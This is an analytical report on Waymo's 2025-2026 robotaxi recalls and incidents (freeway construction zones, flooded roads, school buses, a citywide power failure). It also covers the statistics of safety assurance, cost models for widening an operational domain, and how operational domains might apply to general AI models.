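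Waymo had responded to the Phoenix events with what it calls operational mitigations, meant to make the cars more aware of freeway closures and better at responding to them. These measures suited closures known in advance, but they evidently did not stop a car from steering between cones to avoid something else. A month later, seven cars did that in one day.

Twelve of the 13 incidents happened on two days. Cars that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure, so the incidents were not independent, although the zero-failure rule assumes independence. For assurance, the number of different closures that the software mishandled matters more than the number of cars involved. A test fleet could drive safely through hundreds of construction zones and still never encounter the layout that seven cars would later mishandle in one day.

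Waymo confirmed the pause on 21 May, after a passenger's account of a ride through a construction zone spread online. Public freeway service stopped in all four areas that had it, but the company kept driving on ordinary streets. Quartz (2026) quotes Waymo as saying that it had both restricted freeway driving and notified state and federal regulators voluntarily.

### What Waymo offered as evidence of a repair

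The new software was meant to recognise freeway construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car when it might be inside one. It also improved the response to emergency vehicles there. Waymo changed its procedures so that staff could identify planned closures earlier and give more remote help to a car that had entered one.

Waymo began installing the software four weeks after the May restriction, and every car capable of driverless operation had it by 29 June. Public riders waited another month for freeway trips to resume, as *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported on 29 July. The service restarted in Phoenix, and the Bay Area and Los Angeles were to follow within days, according to *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026). In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, Waymo said it was resuming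 across its whole service area, "including areas with construction".

The recall report lists what the remedy does but includes no test results, such as how many closures the new software had handled correctly or how often it had failed. Waymo's public statement mentioned "advanced scene recognition" and changes to routing, also without figures. The company may have had strong unpublished results, but outsiders could not judge the repair before the cars went back.

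Under the zero-failure rule, engineers need about 3,000 encounters without a mistake to show that a repaired car wrongly enters fewer than one closure in a thousand. The encounters also have to be varied. If 50 cars each pass the same 60 closures, that makes 3,000 encounters but only 60 layouts, which is little evidence of how the cars would handle a new layout. Simulation can supply more layouts, once engineers have checked it against real closures.

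The weeks after the return were also a weak test of the repair. Between the launch in November 2025 and the pause in May 2026, there were recorded incidents on three of about 188 days, or one such day every 63 days. If the repair had achieved nothing and that rate had continued, the chance of having no incidents from 29 July to the end of September would still have been more than a third. Waymo would have needed about six months without a recorded incident to rule out an unchanged rate with 95% confidence, and longer if it was driving less on freeways than before.

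### The October incidents and the ban

The new incidents resembled the old ones. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The last three appear to be the cars that entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. (Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates that event to 5 November instead.)

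A day later, a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back all the lanes behind them to clear the road ahead. The car moved briefly onto the shoulder before an officer blocked its way. Video of the encounter spread widely.

California's DMV restricted part of Waymo's permit on 11 November, using a new power that allowed the company's city service to continue. The department's spokesperson told the broadcaster KQED that driverless freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering active work zones. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, it mattered to the department that these incidents happened after the restrictions and corrections that followed the events of 18 May.

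The order applied only in California, but Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Austin had no public freeway service when Waymo paused it in May, so the company had both restored and expanded the service after the repair. The nationwide pause makes sense if the weakness lies in software that all the cars share. Waymo could not easily have cited its good record in Phoenix as evidence for San Francisco while treating a failure in San Francisco as irrelevant to Phoenix.

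Waymo filed the second freeway recall on 19 November. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the company was still working on a remedy, and at the end of the month the only measure in place was excluding freeways. To return in California, Waymo must show the DMV that it has taken effective corrective action, which according to Potter means proving that the system reliably detects and responds to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has not announced a date or a numerical standard for "reliably".

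Potter also reports that Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. KQED describes California's order as covering testing as well as service. If so, Waymo has to do this testing in other states, and it might have to persuade the DMV with evidence about closures in Arizona or Texas, where cones and signs may differ from those on Route 101.

Waymo calls the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and points out that nobody reported a collision or an injury in the closed-lane events. That counts in its favour, because a car that enters a closed lane may still detect and avoid the workers and machines in it. But 11 entries are too few to establish that such entries are safe. Even if each had a 24% chance of causing a collision, there would be about a 5% chance of no collisions in 11 entries. The company also cites its low overall crash rates, which come mostly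 from comparisons with human drivers on city streets.

Only the closed-lane recall has a clean record. On the same day, Waymo also recalled its fleet over a fault at junctions where a person directs traffic by hand. That recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's signal and then its view of the officer was briefly blocked. Waymo had completed the software update for this fault on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

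### Did the new road cause the freeway failures?

The approved ODD included freeways and freeway construction zones. Construction is foreseeable, and the road authority had scheduled the Phoenix closures, so a closed ramp was not one of the unknown scenarios that developers are supposed to look for under ISO 21448. But Waymo seems not to have known how its software would weigh a row of cones against another danger nearby.

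The spring incidents fit the new-road explanation best. The defect affects only freeway driving, and the recall covers only cars that can drive on freeways without a human. The trade-off between cones and "other freeway hazards" also seems weaker or absent on city streets, where cars drive more slowly and can stop more easily.

The weakness probably came to light when it did because the fleet was driving more freeway miles. Waymo's employees had been taking driverless freeway rides in Phoenix for more than two years before the first incident in the recall. After the service opened to public riders, the fleet made more freeway trips and encountered more closures. To test this explanation, an outsider would need the number of freeway miles in each period. A steady rate of failures per mile would mean that the added driving had revealed a weakness present from the start.

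The autumn incidents fit the failed-repair explanation. Waymo had identified the problem and released software intended to solve it, and its cars then entered closed lanes at least 11 more times. The DMV interprets the sequence the same way. But Waymo attributes the second recall to unusual circumstances, so the software may have been failing for new reasons. A repair can also be properly validated against a target that permits some failures. If Waymo had aimed for one wrong entry in every 10,000 closures, an occasional incident would have been expected.

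That second defence is hard to assess because Waymo has not published a target. Eleven incidents in 40 days look like more than an occasional lapse, but the failure rate depends on how many closures the fleet passed in that time. It would be about one in 900 if the fleet passed 10,000 closures, and one in 9,000 if it passed 100,000.

The sequence also resembles the heavy tail that Koopman describes. "Freeway construction" is one condition in a permit, but it covers many situations. Waymo dealt with planned ramp closures, but cars then drove between cones. After it dealt with that problem, there were more closed-lane incidents, and one car tried to pass a police roadblock.

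### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its sensors detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed down and drove on, as Waymo describes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The defect is that on higher-speed roads, the car might slow for such water without stopping.

Waymo narrowed its approved scope of operation the same day by tightening weather limits and changing its maps. Four days later, its safety board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. In its recall report, filed on 6 May, Waymo described the narrower scope as an interim remedy and said a final one was in development, so NHTSA told the company to file an amended report describing the final remedy.

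The interim limits were not enough for every city. By 21 May, Waymo had paused service in Atlanta and San Antonio because of flooding, as TechCrunch's *Waymo halts freeway rides after robotaxis struggle in construction zones* (2026) reports. A weather limit works only if the company knows in time where the water will be. A storm can flood one underpass and leave the next one dry, and a citywide forecast can't show which underpasses will flood.

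The conditions that led to this event must have been inside the approved ODD, since Waymo had to change the ODD to exclude them. They were also foreseeable, because a flooded lane is a standard example of a triggering condition. The car's software recognised the flooded lane, but the car then made the wrong decision about how to respond.

Of the three explanations, the one that fits best is that Waymo's vehicles met a rare event that was already in scope. According to the recall report, the defect affects systems going back to March 2022, so no recent release introduced it. Over those four years, Waymo's fleet grew and moved into places where flash floods are more common. TechCrunch links the recall to San Antonio, where Waymo had admitted its first public riders less than two months before the event.

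Fleet mileage and service area both contributed to that exposure, and one event is not enough to tell which mattered more. An assessor who compared San Antonio with Phoenix by road type and average rainfall could have missed the danger, because it came from the most intense storms.

### Stopped school buses

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or began to stop, then drove on while the signals were still active. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains why with unusual precision.

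Waymo's software has features that keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, it could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and move the car. The features existed before the release, but the earlier predictions had not combined with them to produce this behaviour.

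Waymo installed the release widely in mid-September and recorded the first known event on 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. The company decided on 30 October to issue a repair outside its normal release schedule and had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November, eight weeks after the first event. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

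The original fault appeared with one version of the software, and neither a wider ODD nor more mileage explains it. School buses were in scope before and after the release, and any developer of a city robotaxi would expect to meet them. The case shows how a change to one part of a driving system can break behaviour that worked before, even if the cars stay on the same streets. Waymo's review before release missed the problem, but its monitoring found a case within about a week of wide deployment.

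In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query covering nearly 3,000 vehicles to find out whether Waymo's update had failed to stop the violations. Claims Journal reports that most violations happened after the date Waymo said it had deployed the update.

The large share of violations after the repair does not by itself show that the repair failed, because the two periods differ greatly in length. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, and the period after the repair contained about ten months of school. If the repair had done nothing and cars had kept passing buses at the same rate, about 83% of the violations would have come afterwards. If it had cut the rate by three quarters, more than half would still have come afterwards, even without any growth in the fleet. To know how well the repair worked, NHTSA needs the number of encounters with stopped buses in each period and the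 cause of each violation.

Continuing violations show that the remedy was incomplete in some sense. The update removed one reason for driving past a bus, but there may be others, such as failing to see the stop arm from an angle. Until the query ends, a failed repair is a plausible explanation here, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the freeways.

### The San Francisco power failure

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and disabled traffic signals across much of the city. Waymo cars stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes, adding to the congestion. The company suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

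Waymo had prepared for dark signals, and its cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. The company said a few days later that its cars treat a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog built up, and some waited in the road for an answer. Waymo said it had introduced these confirmations during its early deployment and was now adapting them to its larger scale.

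This failure came from the number of cars that needed help at once, not from a new kind of road or a bad repair. A power cut was in scope and foreseeable, and a single car could usually handle it. If remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute and 600 cars ask at almost the same time, the last car waits about 15 minutes. With 60 cars, the same staff would clear the queue in 90 seconds.

A larger fleet can reveal rare events sooner, but it can also make an event worse by turning separate short delays into one long one. A developer would not detect this by limiting crashes per mile or by testing a handful of cars at dark signals. The developer has to test the whole service, including its remote staff, with the number of vehicles it intends to run.

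Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts, so that they could proceed more decisively, and by improving its emergency procedures. Large disruptions remained a problem in San Francisco, where disabled Waymo cars were probably partly to blame for congestion on 4 July 2026. Barmann reports that the mayor afterwards asked state regulators for new rules on robotaxis during big events and emergencies.

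### Which explanation fits which failure

The table lists the spring and autumn freeway incidents separately because a repair was made between them. In all five rows, the condition was within the approved ODD and of a kind that could have been foreseen.

| Failure | Best explanation | Strength of the evidence | Remedy | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway construction, spring 2026 | New kind of road, revealed by more driving | Good | Freeways excluded, then new software | 4 weeks to the first updates, 10 to the return of public rides |
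| Closed freeway lanes, autumn 2026 | Inadequate repair | Fairly good | Freeways excluded | No final remedy by the end of November |
| Flooded roads | Rare event already in scope, in more flood-prone places | Fair, from one recorded event | Tighter weather limits and new maps | Same day for the limits; final remedy still in development in May |
| School buses | A faulty release, then possibly an inadequate repair | Strong for the release, open for the repair | New software | 8 weeks from the first known event |
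| Power failure | A larger fleet overloading remote staff | Good | New software and procedures | Service back the next day; software later |

Only the freeway failures followed the addition of a new kind of road, and a greater variety of conditions only partly explains even those. The other failures would have required work even from a company that had never changed the list of conditions in its permit. They also show why a safety case needs more than a complete list of conditions. Waymo knew about construction, floods, school buses and dark traffic signals, but it had misjudged how its cars, or the service as a whole, would respond to particular forms of them.

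### Narrowing the domain as a remedy

Narrowing the ODD is the fastest of these remedies. Waymo restricted driving near possible floods within a day, whereas its software fixes for freeways and school buses took weeks. A restriction also needs less validation than a new software release.

Excluding a condition from the domain works best when the company can identify in advance where it occurs. Freeways are on the map, so Waymo can exclude all of them with near certainty. Excluding only freeways with construction would have kept more of the service running, but workers can move cones overnight, and a car relying on the previous day's list could enter a new closure. Floods are harder to exclude because their location depends on the weather. School buses can appear on almost any city street, and the company could avoid them only by stopping service at certain hours, so new software was the practical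 choice for the school-bus fault.

A narrower domain also has drawbacks. Passengers lose the quicker route, and cars that would have used a freeway drive more miles on city streets, where they meet more pedestrians. Narrowing the domain only postpones the work of assurance. When Waymo applies to return to California's freeways, it will have to show that the new repair works and explain why its evidence for the previous one was inadequate.

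### How far these cases can be generalised

None of the cases has a proper comparison group. To test whether adding freeways raised the overall failure rate, a researcher would want to compare similar fleets with and without freeways, running the same software and driving the same amount. The school-bus case comes closest, since Waymo's engineers could compare behaviour before and after one release. Closed lanes also lack a good human benchmark, although people do drive into construction zones. People also drive past stopped school buses, and Waymo's safety board looked at how often they do so before deciding on that recall, but the report gives no figures.

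Waymo also wrote the recall reports itself. The form's field for the cause of the defect is blank in the reports on freeway construction, floods and school buses, although their descriptions and chronologies partly explain the cause. The freeway report cites "these and other events" in explaining the May restriction, so the count of 13 may be incomplete.

The selection of cases matters more than any of these gaps, because a failure can lead to a recall, a viral video or an order from a regulator, while an expansion that goes well produces no report. Of the ten metropolitan areas Waymo opened to public riders in 2026, only San Antonio appears in these recalls as a possible example of trouble with local conditions. Although the cases can show how an expansion fails, a count of recalls can't show how often expansions fail.

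## Spending and the rival explanations of cost

If learned drivers are costly to assure because of the breadth of their deployment, a company's spending should rise most steeply when it adds freeways or snow. The public accounts are not detailed enough to check this. Alphabet, General Motors and Aurora all publish figures, but none reports its total assurance costs, let alone the costs for a particular ODD.

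### What the accounts contain

Alphabet reports the results of its subsidiary Waymo in a segment called Other Bets. Alphabet's *FAQs and General Information* lists among the segment's other companies Verily and Calico, which work on health and ageing, the drone company Wing, the internet provider GFiber and two investment firms. The segment lost $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026), and another $2.05 billion in the third quarter, according to *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). Adding the segment's revenue to these losses gives total costs of about $7.1 billion for the nine months, 40% more than a year earlier.

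Waymo opened ten metropolitan areas to public riders in those months, but that expansion may not explain the increase. Alphabet attributes the first-half increase to higher pay and higher fees for outside services, without saying which business paid them. It also warns that pay can change without any change in headcount, because employees receive part of it in shares. The segment's revenue stayed at about $1.17 billion although Waymo was carrying many more passengers, so revenue elsewhere in the segment had probably fallen, and costs there may have changed too.

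The segment may also leave out the cost of some of what Waymo uses. Alphabet records shared AI research under a separate heading, which probably includes much of the cost of Genie 3, the Google DeepMind model on which Waymo built its simulator.

Waymo's fundraising shows how much the company can spend, not how much it has spent. In February, Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026) announced a $16 billion investment to expand its fleet and workforce and prepare more than 20 additional cities. Alphabet was to supply $13 billion of it, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026). In October, Waymo borrowed a further $5 billion. DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, reports that some of the loan will help the company grow from 4,000 vehicles to 20,000 by the end of 2027. If each of the 16,000 additional cars cost $100,000,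 a price invented for illustration, they would cost $1.6 billion in total, excluding depots and chargers.

Cruise, GM's former robotaxi company, accumulated more than $10 billion in operating losses and earned less than $500 million after GM bought control in 2016, according to KQED, which drew on GM's filings. Over that time, it offered driverless rides in only a handful of cities. The losses combine research, vehicles, testing and running the service, so they are only an upper limit on what Cruise spent on assurance. Adding GM's investment in Cruise would count some of the money twice, because that investment paid for part of the losses.

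Cyprus Mail's *GM to exit loss making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024) reports that GM expected to cut annual spending from about $2 billion to $1 billion when it stopped funding its Cruise robotaxi business in December 2024. Cruise's engineers were to join the group that develops driver assistance, where a human stays responsible. The expected saving is therefore roughly what GM thought driverless operation would cost on top of assisted driving, though it covers cars, depots and cleaning as well as assurance. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, cited the cost of running a fleet, and Fortune's *General Motors stop funding Cruise robotaxi business* (2024) quotes her on the "considerable time and expense" of expanding one.

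Aurora's accounts are easier to interpret because self-driving trucks are its only business. It lost $270 million in the second quarter of 2026, on revenue of $2 million, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). It spent $211 million on research and development, including new hardware, software and testing, while driving a small number of routes in the southern United States. A year earlier, before it had approved its trucks for night driving or rain, it lost $201 million. The increase coincided with a wider domain, but also with two new generations of hardware and preparations for a much larger fleet.

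### Remote staff, test drivers and test miles

Some companies publish staff numbers, which measure the work more directly than spending does. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars (Waymo, *Advice, not control*, 2026). Keeping 70 posts filled around the clock takes about 300 people working 40 hours a week. Waymo's cars were driving 4 million miles a week, so each hour of an agent's time covered about 340 miles. At an illustrative $40 an hour, the agents would cost about 12 cents a mile, or $25 million a year. Even three times that amount would be less than 1% of the Other Bets segment's costs.

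Only part of the agents' work is assurance. They check whether a car is clean or occupied and suggest ways round obstacles, and the most senior team responds to collisions. Koopman (2026) nevertheless argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that their work belongs in the safety assessment, because the question is whether the robotaxi and its remote assistants are acceptably safe in combination. In one case, federal investigators found that a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus after an agent gave it incorrect information.

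A larger fleet doesn't necessarily need proportionally more agents. Waymo told a Senate inquiry that requests for help have grown more slowly than mileage because the software has improved, and that the cars resolve most requests before an agent answers. At the February ratio, 20,000 cars would need about 470 agents on duty, or about 230 if requests per car halved. But the company also has to staff for unusual days, as the San Francisco power failure showed.

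Outsiders cannot check the trend. All seven companies in the inquiry refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). In its reply, Aurora (2026) also declined to say how many remote staff it has, although it named the two sites where they work.

Test drivers are harder to count. Waymo includes the professional drivers who validate its technology in the hundreds of jobs it brings to the cities it serves, but gives no separate number for them. Even if it did, their hours would combine development and assurance, because the same drive can supply both training data and evidence of safety.

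Test miles have the same problem. In 2020, Waymo reported about 20 million miles on public roads and 15 billion in simulation. The simulated total was about 750 times as large, but that doesn't mean it provided 750 times as much assurance, because a computer can repeat one difficult junction a million times and some of the simulated driving served to develop the software. The miles would be useful for comparing costs only if they were broken down by purpose, condition and release.

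### What each explanation predicts

Spending figures don't isolate the cause, so it is better to work out how effort should change under each explanation, then look for cases where one possible cause changed and the others mostly did not.

| Possible main driver | Effort should rise when a developer | Effort should change little when it |
|---|---|---|
| Network size | Installs a larger network on the same streets | Adds snow but keeps the same size of network |
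| Number of behaviours | Adds driveway pickups in the same district | Adds night driving with the same manoeuvres |
| Releases and vehicle platforms | Updates software often or introduces a new car | Widens the ODD without changing the system |
| Level of safety demanded | Tightens its target for crashes per mile | Widens the ODD under the same target |
| Variety of conditions | Adds freeways, fog or snow | Enters another city with similar roads and weather |
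| Service area | Enters that similar city | Adds a condition within its existing territory |
| Fleet mileage | Puts more cars on the same streets | Spreads the same mileage over more places |

Network size has the least support as an explanation of cost. None of Waymo's twelve review criteria mentions it, and California does not require an amended permit for a larger network. Engineers already cannot follow the calculations of a network with a million parameters line by line, so they lose little by moving to one with a hundred million. A larger network may even be easier to assure if it makes fewer mistakes, as Waymo's larger networks did in simulation, but it costs more to run through billions of simulated miles. No developer has published how many assurance hours a small and a large network need in the same ODD, so the explanation has not been tested.

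The number of behaviours matters more, but it is hard to separate from the variety of conditions. Under Torc's scheme, highway driving involves eight behaviours, each of which must be tested in every kind of weather. Waymo's reply to the Senate gives a small example of an added behaviour. If a car stops in a lane beside the shoulder of a high-speed road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move off the road at 2 mph. As of February 2026, Waymo had used this tool only in training, but it still had to design the tool and train people to use it.

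Aurora's addition of night driving comes closer to isolating the effect of conditions, because the trucks perform the same manoeuvres in the dark. It took about three months, while Waymo took 22 months to open its driverless freeway trips to the public. The difference fits the idea that new behaviours take a lot of work to assure, but the companies, vehicles and passengers differ too much for the comparison to measure that work.

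### Releases, new vehicles and stricter targets

There is better evidence that releases create work even when the ODD stays the same. Waymo repeats its review for software updates that affect safety, and in every release cycle it checks that the cars refuse unsafe suggestions from remote agents. The school-bus fault, which came from an update, shows why these repeated checks matter. A company that released nothing for a year would avoid that work but leave known faults in place.

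A new vehicle has a similar effect. Waymo had driven millions of driverless miles in its Jaguars when it began testing the Hyundai IONIQ 5 in 2026, but it still started with a specialist in the Hyundai. Quartz describes this as a step to validate the technology before driverless operation on a new platform. Old results for the planning software may still apply, but the new car has different blind spots, braking and steering. Waymo also runs two generations of its driving system at once, so a software change may need checking on both.

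Aurora had to divide its resources in the same way. According to its *4Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2026), the company cut back one of its truck fleets in early 2026 to free capacity for validating driverless routes and to prepare for new hardware. It would have had to prepare for the hardware even if it had never added a route.

The required level of safety has the clearest effect in theory. If a developer has to show by driving that its vehicles have a tenth of the human death rate, the zero-failure rule raises the distance from 275 million miles to 2.75 billion, whatever the size of the domain. Under a limit on average risk, expanding the domain never requires that large an increase. In practice, developers don't prove that they meet their safety targets by driving alone, and Waymo has not published its target.

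The demand for safety can also rise abruptly, without any change in a written standard. In October 2023, one of Cruise's cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. The company then stopped driverless operation, and GM reduced its spending on Cruise. Cruise's ODD hadn't grown that month, but regulators and GM now wanted more evidence before they would trust the cars again.

### The three parts of scope

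Of the three kinds of expansion, greater variety is the most plausible major cost, because it calls for the most new analysis and argument. Waymo's launch dates are consistent with this, but calendar time doesn't measure effort. Ten people working on snow for five winters may cost less than two hundred people preparing ten cities in one year.

A larger service area brings recurring work, though some of it seems to be getting cheaper. In early 2026, Aurora began supervised runs on a route of more than 400 miles between Dallas and Laredo and aimed to validate it for driverless operation in the same quarter. The route is mostly the kind of highway its trucks already drove, but it passes through San Antonio, Austin and Waco. Waymo still tests locally for about eight months before its first driverless trip in a city, which suggests that new places still add to costs.

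Fleet mileage mainly affects monitoring, remote help and the investigation of rare events. Waymo's remote desk costs little, which suggests that routine support is not a large part of its spending. But each rare event the fleet meets may require a new analysis and a new software release. Doubling the mileage could therefore add little to the cost of monitoring the cars but much more to the cost of repairing the software.

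### A simple cost model

A model with invented numbers can show how these explanations fit together. Suppose that assurance over several years costs

500 + 40K + 5L + 2R + 0.1M

in millions of dollars. The 500 is the fixed cost of the platform, which includes the simulator, the test tools, the safety case and the analysis of the basic vehicle. K is the number of kinds of condition, L the number of locations, R the number of releases and M the fleet mileage in millions. Each condition thus costs $40 million, each location $5 million and each release $2 million, and monitoring costs 10 cents a mile. None of these prices is an estimate for a real company.

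| Imaginary company | Conditions | Locations | Releases | Miles | Total | Largest term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small pilot | 2 | 1 | 20 | 5 million | $626 million | Platform, 80% |
| Varied roads and weather | 20 | 10 | 60 | 500 million | $1,520 million | Conditions, 53% |
| Many similar cities | 5 | 200 | 60 | 1 billion | $1,920 million | Locations, 52% |
| Constant updates | 5 | 10 | 400 | 500 million | $1,600 million | Releases, 50% |
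| Very large fleet | 5 | 30 | 60 | 10 billion | $1,970 million | Monitoring, 51% |

Any of the five terms can dominate the total, even though the prices never change. The pilot also looks extremely expensive for its size, because its two conditions account for only $80 million of the $626 million total. Dividing that total by the number of conditions would therefore greatly overstate the cost of adding a third.

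The level of safety has no separate term because it changes the unit costs. A stricter target may raise the cost of each condition, location and release at once. A larger network could also raise all three costs if it were slower to simulate.

This version assumes that a release costs the same in a narrow domain as in a wide one, which is unrealistic if engineers have to repeat the tests for every condition after retraining a network. Suppose each release costs $0.4 million for every condition in the ODD. A release still costs $2 million with five conditions, but it costs $8 million with 20. The company with varied roads and weather now pays $480 million for its 60 releases instead of $120 million. If it made 400 releases, they would cost $3.2 billion, far more than everything else combined.

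The total cost of adding a condition now depends on how many releases follow. The developer pays $40 million at the start and $0.4 million to retest the condition with each later release. After 100 later releases, it has spent as much on retesting the condition as on adding it.

Costs grow faster still for a company that widens its domain steadily. If it adds one condition after every ten releases, it will have performed 10 × (1 + 2 + … + K) condition tests once it has made ten releases with K conditions. For ten conditions, that is 550 tests costing $220 million, and for 20 it is 2,100 tests costing $840 million. Doubling the number of conditions almost quadruples the cost of retesting.

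Better tools can reverse the result. If automation cuts the price of a retest by 90%, the 2,100 tests cost $84 million, little more than the cost of adding two new conditions. The developer can also avoid some retests by showing that a change affects only certain conditions. A new speed limit for rain need not trigger tests in dry weather, but a retrained perception network could affect driving in both.

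Waymo's practice probably lies between the two versions, because only part of its review depends on context. An outsider would need staff hours and computing costs per release, broken down by condition, to place the company more exactly. Waymo's withdrawal from freeways could provide a comparison. If releases limited to city streets take much less validation than those before the withdrawal, retesting was a large part of the freeway's cost. The comparison would have to exclude the continuing freeway repair work.

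### The case that scope dominates

Scope could still be the main driver of cost even if the first platform is very expensive. Waymo has already paid for its simulator, review process and first safety case, so its further spending depends on what it adds and what it has to recheck. Freeways, snow and driving on the left bring new hazards, and later releases have to handle them all.

Shared tools don't remove this work entirely, because engineers still have to check the simulator against real recordings of each new condition. The tools make each test cheaper, but the company may respond by adding more conditions and releasing more often, so total effort keeps rising.

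Some of the supposedly fixed cost may also come from scope. Waymo engineered its sixth-generation system with snowier roads in mind. A company that intended to stay in Phoenix might have managed with simpler sensors and no winter programme. If accountants record those costs under the platform, the ODD will look cheaper than it is.

The freeway failures support this argument by showing that the cost of adding a condition can continue long after the company believes it has finished. But the argument generalises from the hardest additions. Aurora's experience with night driving suggests that a new condition can take much less work when the sensors suit it.

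### The case that scope is secondary

The opposing view is that the main difficulty lies in building a vehicle that can drive at all without human supervision and showing that serious failures are rare. Developers spent heavily while their domains were still narrow. Cruise lost over $10 billion with driverless service in a handful of cities, and Aurora lost $270 million in a quarter in which it earned $2 million. If breadth caused most of the cost, these companies should have spent less. BMW also found proof by road testing impractical even for a system that drives only in motorway traffic jams.

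Once a developer has done that, much of the work should be reusable. The transfer experiments suggest that a network trained to respond to cyclists in one city keeps most of that ability in the next. Engineers can run the same scenarios and fill in the same safety case. Aurora calls its driver "sufficiently generalized" to expand across the southern states. A reusable platform should also shorten the wait between driverless operation and public service, as has happened at Waymo.

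This argument is persuasive for ordinary new cities but less so for new conditions. General driving skill reduces the number of mistakes, but assurance still has to establish how many remain. Aurora set aside trucks to validate routes after declaring its driver general enough for them. The early losses are weak evidence of what assurance costs, because Cruise and Aurora were also paying for inventions, vehicles and staff.

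The rival explanations partly describe different stages of a developer's growth. The platform probably accounts for most of a young developer's cost, which is evidence against the claim that learned drivers are expensive to assure only because companies deploy them broadly. For an established developer, variety could plausibly be the largest cost of further expansion, especially if the developer retests every condition with every release. The disagreement depends mainly on the cost of a retest, which no company has published.

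### Operational domains for other AI models

Some other learned systems, like robotaxis, are meant for limited uses. A network that detects tumours in mammograms, for instance, has a stated task, group of patients and type of scanner. A developer who adds a second type of scanner or a younger group of patients widens something much like an ODD, and has to check whether the old evidence still applies and which new errors could occur.

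In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer then at the security company Trail of Bits, proposes extending operational domains to AI systems in general. She argues that developers should define a domain for each system and assess hazards against it. Without one, she considers the risks of a general-purpose model practically impossible to evaluate, because the model has too many possible applications. Calling a language model "safe" without specifying its domain would then be as incomplete as calling a car safe without specifying the roads or weather.

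The proposal works best for a finished product. A bank could define a domain for an assistant that answers customers' account questions in two languages and has no authority to move money. It could then test the assistant on those questions and exclude others. The company that trained the underlying model cannot do the same for every customer, because one may use it to summarise medical records and another to write software. The same person may also move from tax to medication within one conversation. A robotaxi can use a map to stay off freeways, but a filter for medical questions is often itself a learned system that makes errors.

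One response is to divide the work between the model's developer, which assesses general weaknesses, and the companies that build products on the model, which each assess their own domain. Judging by the cost model, however, each new version of the developer's model may require reassessing every product built on it. With a thousand products and four model releases a year, that would mean up to 4,000 reassessments a year, even if no product had changed its purpose.

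Lawmakers have partly avoided defining domains by basing some duties on training computation and developer revenue. The European Union's AI Act (2024) presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and its developer must then evaluate the model and reduce those risks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The European law also has rules that depend on how AI is used, such as to select job applicants or judge creditworthiness.

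Training compute is easy to state in one number, and a regulator can apply the threshold before anyone knows how people will use the model. Legislators use the threshold as a sign that a model may be capable of serious harm in many settings, not as a measure of assurance effort. Compute roughly reflects network size and the amount of training data, and the evidence from driving gives little reason to expect either to determine that effort. Revenue shows whether a company can afford the duties and, very roughly, how much people use its products. A small company that sells a model for choosing drug doses would fall below both thresholds while posing a grave risk to patients.

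Rules triggered by a model's use more closely resemble California's permit amendments for autonomous vehicles. They focus regulators on the people who could be harmed and the evidence needed to protect them. But they can fail to cover dangers that come from the model's abilities rather than its approved purpose, such as help with a cyberattack. A regulator worried about dangers from both use and abilities has reason to adopt both kinds of rule.

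The comparison with driving is also limited because a robotaxi has a defined task: taking passengers to their destination without hitting anyone or breaking traffic law. People ask a general-purpose model to do thousands of different things, and may disagree about whether its answer to a political or personal question was good. Somebody has to decide what counts as a failure before an assessor can estimate how often the model fails.

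Miles also give driving a common, though imperfect, unit of exposure. A language model's answers are less comparable, since one could be a line of poetry and another the design of an electrical circuit. The zero-failure rule still works within a narrow use. If a model answers about 3,000 representative tax questions without a serious error, an assessor can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than one in a thousand of its answers to such questions contain a serious error. But the result doesn't apply to circuit design, and the assessor has to recognise every serious error, whereas a car crash is usually obvious.

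Finally, developers of autonomous vehicles can compare their vehicles' crash rates with those of human drivers, using police and insurance records from the same cities. Few other professions have similar records. Nobody counts how many mistakes accountants make per thousand questions, or how much harm those mistakes cause, so the developer of an AI model may know how often it gets tax questions wrong but have no human error rate to compare that with.
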